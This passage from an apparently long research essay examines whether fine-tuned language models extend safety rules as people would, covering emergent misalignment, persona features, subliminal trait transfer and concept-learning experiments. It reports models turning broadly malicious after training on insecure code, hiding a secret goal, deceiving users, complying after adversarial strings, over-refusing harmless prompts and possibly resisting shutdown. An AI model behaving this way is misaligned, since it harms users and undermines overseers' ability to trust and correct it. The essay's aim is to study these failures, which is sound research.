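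Finally, even a perfect match wouldn't show that human text was responsible. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) review evidence that systems trained separately on text, images, sound and brain signals arrive at similar geometries. In one experiment they describe, researchers recorded brain activity in people and macaques looking at the same 92 pictures of objects. Pictures that produced similar activity in people tended to do so in macaques too. Macaques can't read, so some of the geometry that people and language models share may have sources other than text, which counts against (c) for objects.

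Evidence from macaques doesn't tell us much about more alien learners, because macaques have eyes and brains much like ours and share a long ancestry with us. Ramidi and Scharp raise the same doubt about the AI systems. All the available data come from people living on Earth, so the common structure may reflect those conditions rather than something any learner would discover. They reject others' stronger view that such systems are converging on a fundamental level of reality.

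### A more direct measurement

The odd-one-out task could test the thesis more directly if it used requests instead of objects, with one option resembling a reference request in wording and the other resembling it in harm. If the reference is "How can I get into my ex-wife's email?", the first option could be "How can I get into my own email after losing the password?", which harms nobody, and the second could be "How can I find out who my ex-wife has been writing to?", which has much the same purpose as the reference. Researchers would write several hundred of these triplets and record which option each model, before any safety training, treats as closer to the reference.

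They would then fine-tune each model on refusals of only the reference requests, plus answers to enough harmless requests to stop it from refusing everything. Next, they would test which of the options it refuses. People would see the same refusals and guess which of the options the company would also want refused. The comparison would be case by case, because an average over thousands of pairs could hide an error about one request.

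The best measure of similarity to use before training is probably Malladi and colleagues', which is based on how small weight changes affect a network's answers. It is closer to what fine-tuning uses than the model's stated opinion or the distance between its hidden states. If it predicted the refusals and the other measures didn't, much of the existing work on concept geometry would be measuring the wrong kind of similarity for this purpose.

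Success would show that a human-like geometry leads to human-like refusals, the part of (b) that the object studies leave open. To find out whether the geometry comes from human text, researchers would have to repeat the measurement on models whose pretraining text differs in known ways. To check that the geometry itself affects refusals, they would also need to alter it in a single model, for instance by moving its representations of requests about consent closer to those of similarly worded requests, and see whether its refusals change to match.

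## What fine-tuning on a few examples selects

A lesson may spread to new cases because the new requests resemble those in the examples. Another explanation is that the model links the sample answers to a character who would plausibly have given them. Human text contains a lot of information about which kinds of people say which kinds of things, so a model that can predict it may make this link from a handful of answers. The character then determines how the model responds in many cases not covered by the examples.

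### From an answer to a character

Marks and colleagues call this the persona selection model. On this view, fine-tuning a model on a request and an answer should make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. The characters come from pretraining and include real people, fictional people and earlier AI systems. Fine-tuning makes some of them more likely in the assistant's role and others less likely.

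This would explain why Bianchi and colleagues' model extended its refusals from burglary guides to dangerous tips. Someone who won't explain how to break into a house probably won't recommend pushing a potato into an exhaust pipe. A character who refused the first request and agreed to the second would fit the training examples just as well, but few such people appear in books or on web forums.

The persona selection model also predicts different effects from training on answers that look equally safe. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its confidential instructions private. The developer could train it to claim ignorance of them, or to say that it can't share them. Both answers protect the instructions, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to produce an assistant more willing to lie.

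In the strictest version of the idea, fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule, with characters in place of rules. Suppose pretraining makes an honest programmer 99 times as plausible as a saboteur. When a user asks for ordinary code, the honest programmer leaves an unmentioned security hole one time in 100, and the saboteur does so one time in two. Each such answer favours the saboteur by 50 to 1. The first cuts the honest programmer's lead to about 2 to 1, and the second puts the saboteur ahead by about 25 to 1. If the user had instead asked for insecure code, perhaps to test a security tool, both characters would have supplied it and the odds would have stayed at 99 to 1.

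Real models shift far more slowly than this, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The example still shows how the same code can be strong evidence about a character after one request and none after another.

### A lesson about code that spread to other topics

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a case in which fine-tuning seems to have selected a character nobody wanted. Nadaf (2026) summarises their results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which has weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected,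 and 6% of the time on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance.

The lower figure is probably the better guide to how far the effect spreads, since selected questions tend to produce the strongest effect. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude garbled text, at least 50 for coherence.

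Betley and colleagues then fine-tuned on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Similarity of topic can't easily explain this, because both sets of examples were about code and neither was about dictators. The main difference was what the answers implied about the person giving them. Someone who puts security holes in a stranger's program without saying so may well be malicious, while someone who writes the same code for a class is probably a teacher.

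The examples also underdetermine the rule to be learned. All 6,000 fit both the narrow rule "leave security holes in code", which doesn't apply to questions about dictators, and the broad rule "behave maliciously". A learner that relied on the size principle would have chosen the narrow rule, because it covers fewer cases. But the model often answered as if it had learned the broad rule, so something other than the examples must have favoured it.

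Marks and colleagues describe a related experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. No rule about birds leads to that answer, but a person who used those names would probably have lived around then.

The same reasoning suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers who have to train on insecure code can change the requests to explicitly ask for insecure code, and the model then doesn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

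The broad lesson doesn't seem to depend on how fast or in what pattern a model learns. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. When one run learned the advice at least as well as another, it behaved at most slightly better elsewhere, by about two points out of 100 on 320 test questions about harmful behaviour. They tested only one model and one set of advice, so a different method might still lead to a narrower lesson.

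However, misalignment spreads unevenly, in a way that doesn't entirely fit the idea of a single bad character. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 sets of bad examples from three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on each set and tested it on all 12. Bad behaviour spread more easily to a new topic than to a new task. For example, a model that had learned to give bad medical tutoring was likely to be a bad finance tutor too, but less likely to write harmful critiques.

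A malicious character would presumably do harm in every task, but these models do more harm in some tasks than in others. Part of the reason is that some requests leave little room for harm. It is easy to give bad advice about a risky financial decision, but hard to summarise a passage of mathematics harmfully without writing nonsense. When Askin and colleagues asked an AI judge to rate how much room each request left, they found that models gave more misaligned answers to requests with more room. But this doesn't explain why models trained on bad tutoring gave considerably worse answers than models trained on bad critiques to the same tutoring requests. The models therefore seem to have learned something about how to do a particular job badly, as well as something about character.

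### Finding the character inside the model

If fine-tuning selects a character, some pattern of internal activity should correspond to it, and changing that pattern should change the behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe evidence of this from Wang and colleagues, who found a feature in the internal activity of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became stronger when the model was emergently misaligned. Strengthening the feature made misaligned behaviour more common, and weakening it made it less common. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

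Wang and colleagues found this feature in models that were already misaligned, so it might have been a by-product of the bad training. Nadaf tried to rule this out by finding the pattern before any such training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model already trained as an assistant, the same answer twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as cautious. Because the words of the answer were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity over those words had to come from the description of the speaker.

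Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated topics, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference for each. On average, the directions for one topic overlapped with those for another by about half, compared with less than a tenth of one percent for randomly chosen directions. The model therefore had a fairly general way of representing a reckless speaker before anyone fine-tuned it on bad advice.

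He then tested what the pattern does:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune on bad advice, with no other change | 27.7% |
| Remove the pattern from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Remove random directions instead | 27.5% |
| Add the pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% |
| Add a random direction of the same strength | None |

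These results strongly support a causal role, but the second row is weaker evidence than it looks because the model in that row also stopped giving the bad advice in its training examples. Nadaf had hoped it would keep the narrow lesson and lose only the broad one. Removing the pattern may have left the model unable to play a bad adviser of any kind, in which case it had no narrow lesson to generalize. When Nadaf instead removed the pattern after fine-tuning, while the model was writing its answers, misalignment fell by only about 36%. The rest may depend on other parts of the model's activity.

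A more serious problem for the persona explanation is that Nadaf couldn't reproduce the effect of the educational framing in the model's answers. He fine-tuned the model on both versions of Betley and colleagues' code. The models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version, so if anything the framing increased misalignment.

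He did find the expected effect with a finer measurement, which compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed good and bad answers. On 69% of the groups of test questions, one training step on the insecure code pushed these probabilities further towards the bad answers than one step on the educational version did. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions gave. Relative to the size of the step, harmless chat data pushed harder in the same direction than insecure code did. So in this model, only a small part of the change comes from what the examples imply about their author.

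Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got stronger effects in four open models from three developers. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time. The researchers then chose about 30 features per model that this training had strengthened or weakened and that seemed relevant, such as ones for sarcasm or manipulation. About a fifth of these features could produce misalignment in a well-behaved model when strengthened. One of them, in Google's Gemma 3, normally responds to attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode. Strengthening it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

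The features that worked produced different kinds of bad character. In another Google model, one feature led to fantasies of world domination, another to rigid moralising about men and women, and a third to calls for mass mobilisation. A model can apparently adopt any of several such characters, and the examples alone don't determine which.

### Where the characters come from

These interventions show that character-like patterns affect behaviour, but the thesis also requires the patterns to come from human text. Nadaf's experiment can't show this, because he started with a model already trained as an assistant, and that training might have created or sharpened the pattern. Marks and colleagues cite better evidence from Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in several models' activity that tracks how assistant-like a character is. The same direction exists in the pretrained-only versions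 of those models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace the bad characters to particular kinds of writing. The models' pretraining text is undisclosed, so they used a million web pages from a public collection instead, and ranked the pages by how strongly each activated the features that produce misalignment. The top pages included fan sites about villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and opinion posts on political and moral subjects. Features for sarcasm activated on mocking text about almost any subject.

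If these pages had taught the models the bad characters, training on them again might bring the characters out. Vetter and colleagues wrote a matching request for each page, cleaned up the text while keeping its content and tone, and fine-tuned three models on the results. This didn't reliably bring the characters out. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and answers based on the same pages. Training on these produced misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, with few incoherent ones. When the new dialogues were based on randomly chosen pages instead, the rate for the same model and settings was 4.0%.

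The content of the pages mattered, but only after another model had turned it into dialogue. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than teach a new one. An essay about a villain is poor material for this because it doesn't show the assistant behaving like one. Something about machine-written text could instead make the difference, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

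Zhang and colleagues' results favour the first possibility. To avoid subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output, they used human answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. One training set contained the most upvoted answer to each question, and the other contained the most downvoted. Both led to broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers led to more. Human writing can therefore produce the effect, at least when people wrote it as answers to questions. The two studies used different models, though, so the form of the text may not be the only reason their results differ.

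The persona selection model doesn't easily explain the result with upvoted answers. Somebody who writes the most popular answer on a chemistry site is presumably knowledgeable and helpful, so a model that moved towards such a character should not have become misaligned. A simpler explanation is that training on almost anything new can undo some of a model's earlier safety training, a form of catastrophic forgetting. The model would then drift back towards its behaviour after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found limited support for this. Misaligned models tended to do badly on the same questions as the purely pretrained model, but the average correlation was only about 0.3 for the two larger sets of questions, so the models hadn't simply returned to an earlier state.

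Researchers can learn more by changing the pretraining itself. Askin and colleagues did this with a small network and an artificial world that contained no human text. Each input was a string of symbols standing for a chain of steps, and each task was to pick out certain steps, such as the last. Every task also had a second possible answer, such as the first step. They labelled this second kind of answer "misaligned", although it was harmless. They trained the network to give the first kind of answer for every task in every topic, then fine-tuned it to give the second kind for one task in one topic.

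On the task the network had learned least well, raising the second kind of answer from 32.5% to 100% of the pretraining examples increased its spread to other topics from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. Pretraining data can thus change how far a network extends the same fine-tuning examples, but the effect may be small for tasks it already does well.

This experiment also shows that a narrow lesson can spread in a network whose training data contains no people or stories, so spreading is not enough to show that a model has human biases. But the artificial lesson spread mostly to the same task in other topics, which is a much shorter jump than from insecure code to dictators. Human text may be necessary for the longer jump, but no experiment described here tests that.

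### Changing what the text says about AI

The characters in pretraining text include AI systems, and many of them behave badly. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, how it differed from other assistants, and they wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, including words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued the reasoning by describing the goal as making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in discussions of AI disaster, and it is very hard to see how anything in the model's later training could have rewarded this answer.

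Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such material affects behaviour more generally. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding more artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models notably more misaligned, while adding more about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later assistant training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also addresses the concern that a model trained on descriptions of AI behaving badly may come to behave that way, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

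This is some of the best evidence that pretraining text shapes what a model does after fine-tuning, because Tice and colleagues controlled the text directly instead of comparing unrelated models. It is less relevant to how models extend examples. The added documents described how AI systems behave, so they may have taught the models what to expect of an AI in general, rather than which feature to pick out of a set of refusals. The documents were also artificial, so the result doesn't depend on people having written them.

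Descriptions can affect behaviour without any demonstrations. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Marks and colleagues want developers to use this by adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text. They think such stories matter most for traits that ordinary characters rarely need, such as being comfortable with being switched off or with working alongside many copies of oneself. Human text offers few good models for these traits. A bias towards human characters could even lead an AI to resist being switched off, since most people in stories try to stop anyone who plans to kill them.

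### Human categories and the wrong choice

The experiments support a weaker form of claim (b) than the thesis needs. Models often generalise from examples to categories that people recognise, such as "a malicious programmer" or "someone from the nineteenth century", and at least some of the patterns behind this already exist after pretraining. But a category that people recognise may not be the one the developer intended. "Malicious programmer" and "insecure code" are both familiar categories, and both are common in human text. A model with human biases may therefore choose a sensible human category and still get the safety rule wrong.

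It is also easier to recognise a line afterwards than to predict it. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers, and they later looked for the character that explained it. Human text contains so many characters that somebody could probably find one to fit almost any result. For example, when Qwen3-8B refused harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, one could say that its training had selected a nervous official, but the rule "refuse anything alarming" describes the behaviour equally well without a character.

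The educational framing and inoculation prompting are better evidence, because the persona explanation implies beforehand which way each should move the result. Nadaf's failure to find the framing effect in his models' answers therefore matters more than it would if people had only noticed the pattern afterwards. But his models gave few misaligned answers in either condition, so the test may have been too weak to detect the effect.

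### Behaviour that doesn't look like anyone's

Marks and colleagues discuss several behaviours that seem to count against their account. Language models sometimes answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, despite being good at mathematics. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one Claude model worked out that it does but answered that it doesn't, then apologised and corrected itself. Researchers have also found near-meaningless strings of characters that make models comply with harmful requests. It is hard to imagine a person becoming more willing to help a criminal after reading such a string.

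Marks and colleagues reply that the model is trying to portray a human-like character and failing. They compare it to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have believed this, in which case the mistake reveals a gap in the author's knowledge, not a strange character. This is reasonable for each example, but it makes the account harder to test. If human-like behaviour supports the account and inhuman behaviour is a failed attempt at being human-like, very little can count against it. Marks and colleagues do name one thing that would count against it, text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a story whose author hides coded messages in the numbers.

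For safety rules, why a model fails may matter less than the fact that it fails. Even if fine-tuning has selected the right character, the model can still break the rule if a string of punctuation interferes with how it portrays that character.

They are also unsure whether the character explains everything an assistant does. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to portray a knowledgeable person who lies about the Olympics. Or it might normally portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In that case the system would deceive the user even though neither character lies.

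Both solutions fit the training examples, but they probably lead to different behavior outside them. A model that had learned to portray a liar might lie about other subjects, while one that had learned to switch would deceive people only in situations that trigger the switch. An auditor who looked for signs of dishonesty in the character could miss the second kind of deception.

There is also direct evidence that fine-tuning adds new features. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the fine-tuned model, but such features often concern behaviour that pretrained models don't have, including refusal. So part of what makes an assistant follow safety rules may develop during fine-tuning, even if the concepts it relies on come from human text.

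### The actress

Yudkowsky and Soares object to a different step in the argument. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another part of the online supplement to their book, they deny that learning to predict people makes a system like people. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. She has to know them as individuals, because a general impression of drunkenness wouldn't let her tell Alice's next remark from Carol's. Nobody would expect this to make her drunk. Being drunk would make her predictions worse, so training that rewarded accuracy would tend to keep her sober.

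Yudkowsky and Soares think that whatever a language model uses to predict people will not be very human-like. People often predict others by putting themselves in their place, which suggests that a model might learn to predict anger by becoming angry. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works for people because their brains are alike, so one person can use their own brain as a rough copy of another's. A language model starts out nothing like the people it has to predict, so they expect it to find some other method.

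Yudkowsky and Soares also apply this to kindness. If a company trained an AI only on humanity's kindest words, they would expect it to express beautiful sentiments, perhaps well enough to make them cry, but "It wouldn't be real." As of late 2024, they knew of nobody who had tried this. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI loosely resemble that experiment, and they improved behaviour. This doesn't refute the argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a better performance.

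Marks and colleagues' evidence about internal features gives a partial answer. Some features that are active when people in pretraining text are sarcastic, secretive or flattering also make the assistant behave that way when strengthened. The assistant's conduct therefore depends on some of the same internal patterns that the model uses to represent people, rather than on a wholly separate system that only consults a description of human behaviour.

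This shows that the assistant is one more role and that the roles share many of the same mechanisms, but the model could still have goals apart from those roles. An actress uses the same skills to play Alice and Carol, and finding those skills in her brain wouldn't show what she wants when she isn't acting. To answer the argument fully, researchers would need evidence about what the model does when it isn't playing the assistant.

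The little evidence of this kind is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a plain request for a poem about cats, without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. A pretrained model would do much the same, and there was no sign of a hidden agent with its own goals. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss. The assistant would get a harmless probability problem if the coin landed heads, and would have to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the pretrained version typically gave both outcomes about the same probability across many such tests.

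In the coin test, the model was writing the user's words, so the assistant's preferences affected text outside the assistant's role. Either the underlying model acquired those preferences, or the assistant's traits spread to the other roles the model plays. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the question. But here, whatever lay outside the role shared the assistant's aversion to helping a poisoner, which is at least not what one would expect if its goals were entirely alien.

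### Knowing a rule and acting on it

The actress argument weakens claim (b) less than it might seem to, because the claim is only about noticing the right feature, and a good enough actress could do that. She could play a conscientious adviser so well that she refused the same requests such a person would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares question her disposition, meaning whether her refusals reflect anything that would last if she stopped playing the part.

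Studies of emergent misalignment suggest that bad examples change which of its abilities a model uses and destroy few of them. Vetter and colleagues took a Gemma 2 model that gave misaligned answers 27.5% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Strengthening a single feature, associated with polite expressions of uncertainty, cut the rate to 1.25% without retraining, so the model must still have had most of what it needed to behave well. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning on good examples from almost any one topic and task also brought misaligned answers on a broad set of questions close to zero.

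The same looseness makes the disposition hard to secure. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt tried to prevent misalignment by pushing a smaller model's activity away from the bad character during fine-tuning, but misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt think the training compensated for the push, leaving the model further towards the bad character once the push was removed. Developers who want a model to act on a safety rule therefore have to check how it behaves after training, under the conditions in which people will use it. A test of whether it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones would probably give much the same result before and after its behaviour changed.

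## Where language models extend concepts differently from people

A model can correctly identify harmful requests and still generalize from a set of examples differently than a person would. Researchers can check for this by giving people and models the same few examples and comparing how they treat new cases. The number game works well for this because psychologists have already collected many human answers to compare with a model's.

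### Guessing a hidden rule

Bazigaran and Sohn ran the game on o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. They used 255 sets of one to four example numbers and asked about every number from 1 to 100. The human answers came from a public collection by Bigelow and Piantadosi, in which at least nine people judged each number. Bazigaran and Sohn compared both sets of answers with Tenenbaum's Bayesian model. On average, o1-mini's answers diverged from it by 0.56 and people's by 0.36.

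People and o1-mini differed most when they saw only one example. People who saw a single number tended to accept its neighbours and some numbers that fitted a simple rule, such as multiples of five, while o1-mini accepted little besides the number it had seen. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the Bayesian model as people's were.

To find out why, Bazigaran and Sohn tried several altered versions of the Bayesian model. One had no prior and chose the rule under which the examples were most probable. It was the worst match for people (0.66) and the best match for o1-mini (0.42). Such a learner never goes beyond its examples. If o1-mini learned this way, that would be a problem for claim (b), because human text is supposed to supply a prior.

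The yes/no format may exaggerate the difference. Suppose the example is 10, and one person accepts everything up to 15 while another accepts everything up to 30. Each has a sharp cutoff, but average acceptance across many such people falls gradually, much as the Bayesian model predicts. Ten runs of one language model are more like asking the same person ten times, so they could produce a sharp cutoff even if the model extended the rule as an ordinary person would. The Bayesian model also only approximates human judgments. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) starts a neural network from Tenenbaum's model to study what the original misses.

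Newer models also differ from people, sometimes in the opposite direction. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 language models on 258 published psychology experiments. In one trial of the number game, people and models saw the examples 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only two of 11 people thought it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd.

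People had good reason to hesitate. There are 25 whole numbers from 15 to 39 and 50 odd numbers up to 100, so by the size principle the examples are 8 times (2³) as probable under "from 15 to 39" as under "odd numbers". But there are far more possible ranges than simple rules, which makes any particular range less plausible beforehand. A careful learner would treat both as possible. The three models settled on one, and o1-mini seems to have done the same with its much narrower rule.

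Wu and colleagues chose this trial because it showed such clear disagreement, so it isn't representative. Across all the text experiments, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while the comparable figure for two groups of people was about 93%. Unreliable human data can explain only part of the gap. When the researchers repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants, the new answers accounted for an average of 84% of the variation in the original ones, and Gemini's accounted for 62%.

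In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, Gemini was right 73% of the time and people 79%, which isn't a significant difference, so the models didn't diverge from people simply by being more accurate. Claude and Gemini tended to match people poorly on the same experiments, even though different companies made them, so much of the divergence probably comes from something they share.

These results contrast with how well language models handle familiar categories. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave small models four members of a category and measured the probabilities the models then assigned to other words. People had supplied the members of each category, and the categories ranged from birds to prime numbers to good personal qualities. The probability of other members rose much more than that of non-members.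 The models had only been pretrained, so the ability must have come from pretraining.

To examine how the models did this, Lepori and colleagues averaged the representations of the four words and applied one fixed transformation, which strengthens some features and weakens others. The result predicted the models' internal response to new sets of examples more than 80% as well as the best possible method that ignores word order. The transformation also worked on categories the researchers had left out when fitting it. The models therefore seem to have learned, in general, which features usually matter when things belong together. For example, the researchers suggest, a model might learn that being a bird matters more than having a vowel as the second letter.

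The models had to pick out what the examples shared, which is close to the noticing that (b) requires. This makes the result better evidence for (b) than a map of similarities. But people already have names for most of these categories, and the models might do worse when the right category is new to them.

### A verb without a meaning

Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tested this with a made-up verb, "blorked". People saw it only in active sentences, such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___", and learned by trial and error which nouns went where. The subjects were white things (egg, sheep, pearl, milk) and the objects were red things (tomato, lobster, ruby, blood). No English verb seems to work like this, so it was hard to treat "blorked" as a synonym for a familiar verb.

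The test included passive sentences, such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___", in which the white and red things must swap places. People placed the nouns about as accurately in these as in active sentences. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the same active sentences, and all six did worse on the passive ones. One was BERT, which had followed sentence structure almost perfectly in Warstadt and Bowman's tense task, where the verbs were real.

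In a second experiment, buildings blorked vehicles, which loosely fits rare verbs such as "shelter", and the results were the same. In a third, people blorked drinks, which fits "drink" and "sip". This time BERT, Meta's Llama 3.2 and some versions of GPT-BERT handled the passive at least as well as the active. Wilson and Frank conclude that these models succeed by analogy with a verb whose meaning fits, whereas people can rely on grammatical form alone.

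The largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, so today's leading models might do better. The models were also compared only with people who had learned the active pattern, because the researchers excluded 16 of 56 participants from the first experiment and 22 of 62 from the second, mostly for not learning it well enough. But the researchers chose the models' training settings that worked best on passive sentences, which should have helped the models.

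This experiment is closer to safety training than the number game is, because the models learned by fine-tuning. Its implications for (b) are mixed. A tendency to rely on meaning may be useful, because whether a request is harmful depends mostly on what it means. But a model that extends rules by analogy with familiar cases could have trouble with a harmful act unlike any of them, such as a new kind of fraud that doesn't resemble ordinary theft or lying.

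Children also learn what kind of feature usually defines a category. After learning that balls are round and blocks are square, they come to expect objects that share a new name to share a shape too. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested for this in small networks trained on artificial sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". All blickets had the same shape ("mundi"), but their colours and textures varied. The networks chose the right shape for every noun they had trained on, but scored only 50% to 52% on new nouns, where chance is 50%.

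The second result is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the main test, the networks had to choose which of two shapes belonged to a new noun without seeing any example of it, so no learner could have done better than guess. In a fairer follow-up, Cacioli first gave the networks one sentence about a "zull". The right shape's average rank among the candidates then improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the networks were asked about a different new noun, so they hadn't connected the shape with zulls. The largest network had 25.6 million parameters and represented all new nouns almost identically, because it had never trained on them. The result is therefore weak evidence about models thousands of times larger that have learned from real text.

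### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through seemingly unrelated output. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than before.

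This can happen because the same weights affect both the numbers a model writes and the animals it prefers. For example, a tiny model could have two weights, *a* and *b*, that start at 0. Its preference for cats is *a* + *b*, and its tendency to write the digit 7 is *a*. Training a teacher to prefer cats raises both weights to 1, so the teacher also writes more 7s. Training a student with the same starting weights only to copy the extra 7s raises its *a* to 1. The student's preference for cats then rises from 0 to 1, half the teacher's increase, although nothing in its training mentioned cats. In another model, where *a* had no effect on the preference for cats, training on the same 7s would leave that preference unchanged.

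*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a more general version. Let *t* be the change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and *s* the change that the student undergoes when it trains on the numbers. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

‖s‖² − 2 s·t

The product *s*·*t* is positive when the two changes point partly in the same direction. In that case, if the student's step is small enough, the second term is larger than the first and the student moves closer to the teacher. In the tiny model, *t* is (1, 1) and *s* is (1, 0), so the squared distance falls from 2 to 1.

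This explanation suggests that the two models need to start from the same weights, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that didn't. Tang, Anand and Paulo later found exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They gave small models a favourite animal and compared their students with control students, which had trained on numbers from a model without one. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up liking the animal more than any control did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their pretraining text in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. A shared base therefore isn't necessary, but with number lists it usually makes the effect much stronger.

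Tang and colleagues also tested which feature of the number lists passes on the preference. They made new lists that used each number about as often as the teacher did but were otherwise random. In the Pythia models, these lists passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect. This means that much of the effect there came from which numbers the teacher overused, as with the 7s in the tiny model. In the OLMo models, the new lists passed on only 5% to 36%.

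Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when there were none. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Most of the detailed evidence concerns favourite animals, and more serious traits might behave differently.

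Even if the effect is fragile, it is the clearest evidence that a model can learn behaviour from examples in a way no person would. In the number game, people and models interpret the same examples differently, but one can see how the examples led to each answer. Here, a list of numbers gives a reader no more reason to love cats than to love dogs. Training on the numbers changes the student because it moves weights that also affect its answers about animals. Malladi and colleagues' measure of similarity, which depends on small weight changes, could therefore place a list of numbers close to a question about pets, while a map of human concepts would not.

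Checking what training examples mean may not be enough to keep unwanted traits out of a model. Suppose a company has a model write 10,000 refusals, and reviewers approve every one. If that model has an unwanted trait, a closely related model trained on the refusals could acquire it.

Image-recognition networks provided an earlier example of learning that people can't follow. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that altering a picture in ways too small for a person to see could make a network mislabel it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues later trained networks on pictures altered in this way, with labels that looked wrong to people, and the networks still learned to recognise ordinary pictures fairly well. They must have been using patterns that help to identify objects but that people don't notice. These networks learned from labelled photographs instead of large amounts of text,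 so they are only weak evidence against (b).

### What a difference from people proves

People also differ in how they extend the examples. The two people who accepted 41 extended them just as the models did, so this way of extending them is not foreign to people. Models also vary less than people do. Wu and colleagues found that repeated runs of GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability found across people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. A model can therefore fail to reproduce the range of human opinion even if each of its answers is one that many people would give. This matters more to psychologists who want to simulate a group of people than to a company that wants its model to follow one policy.

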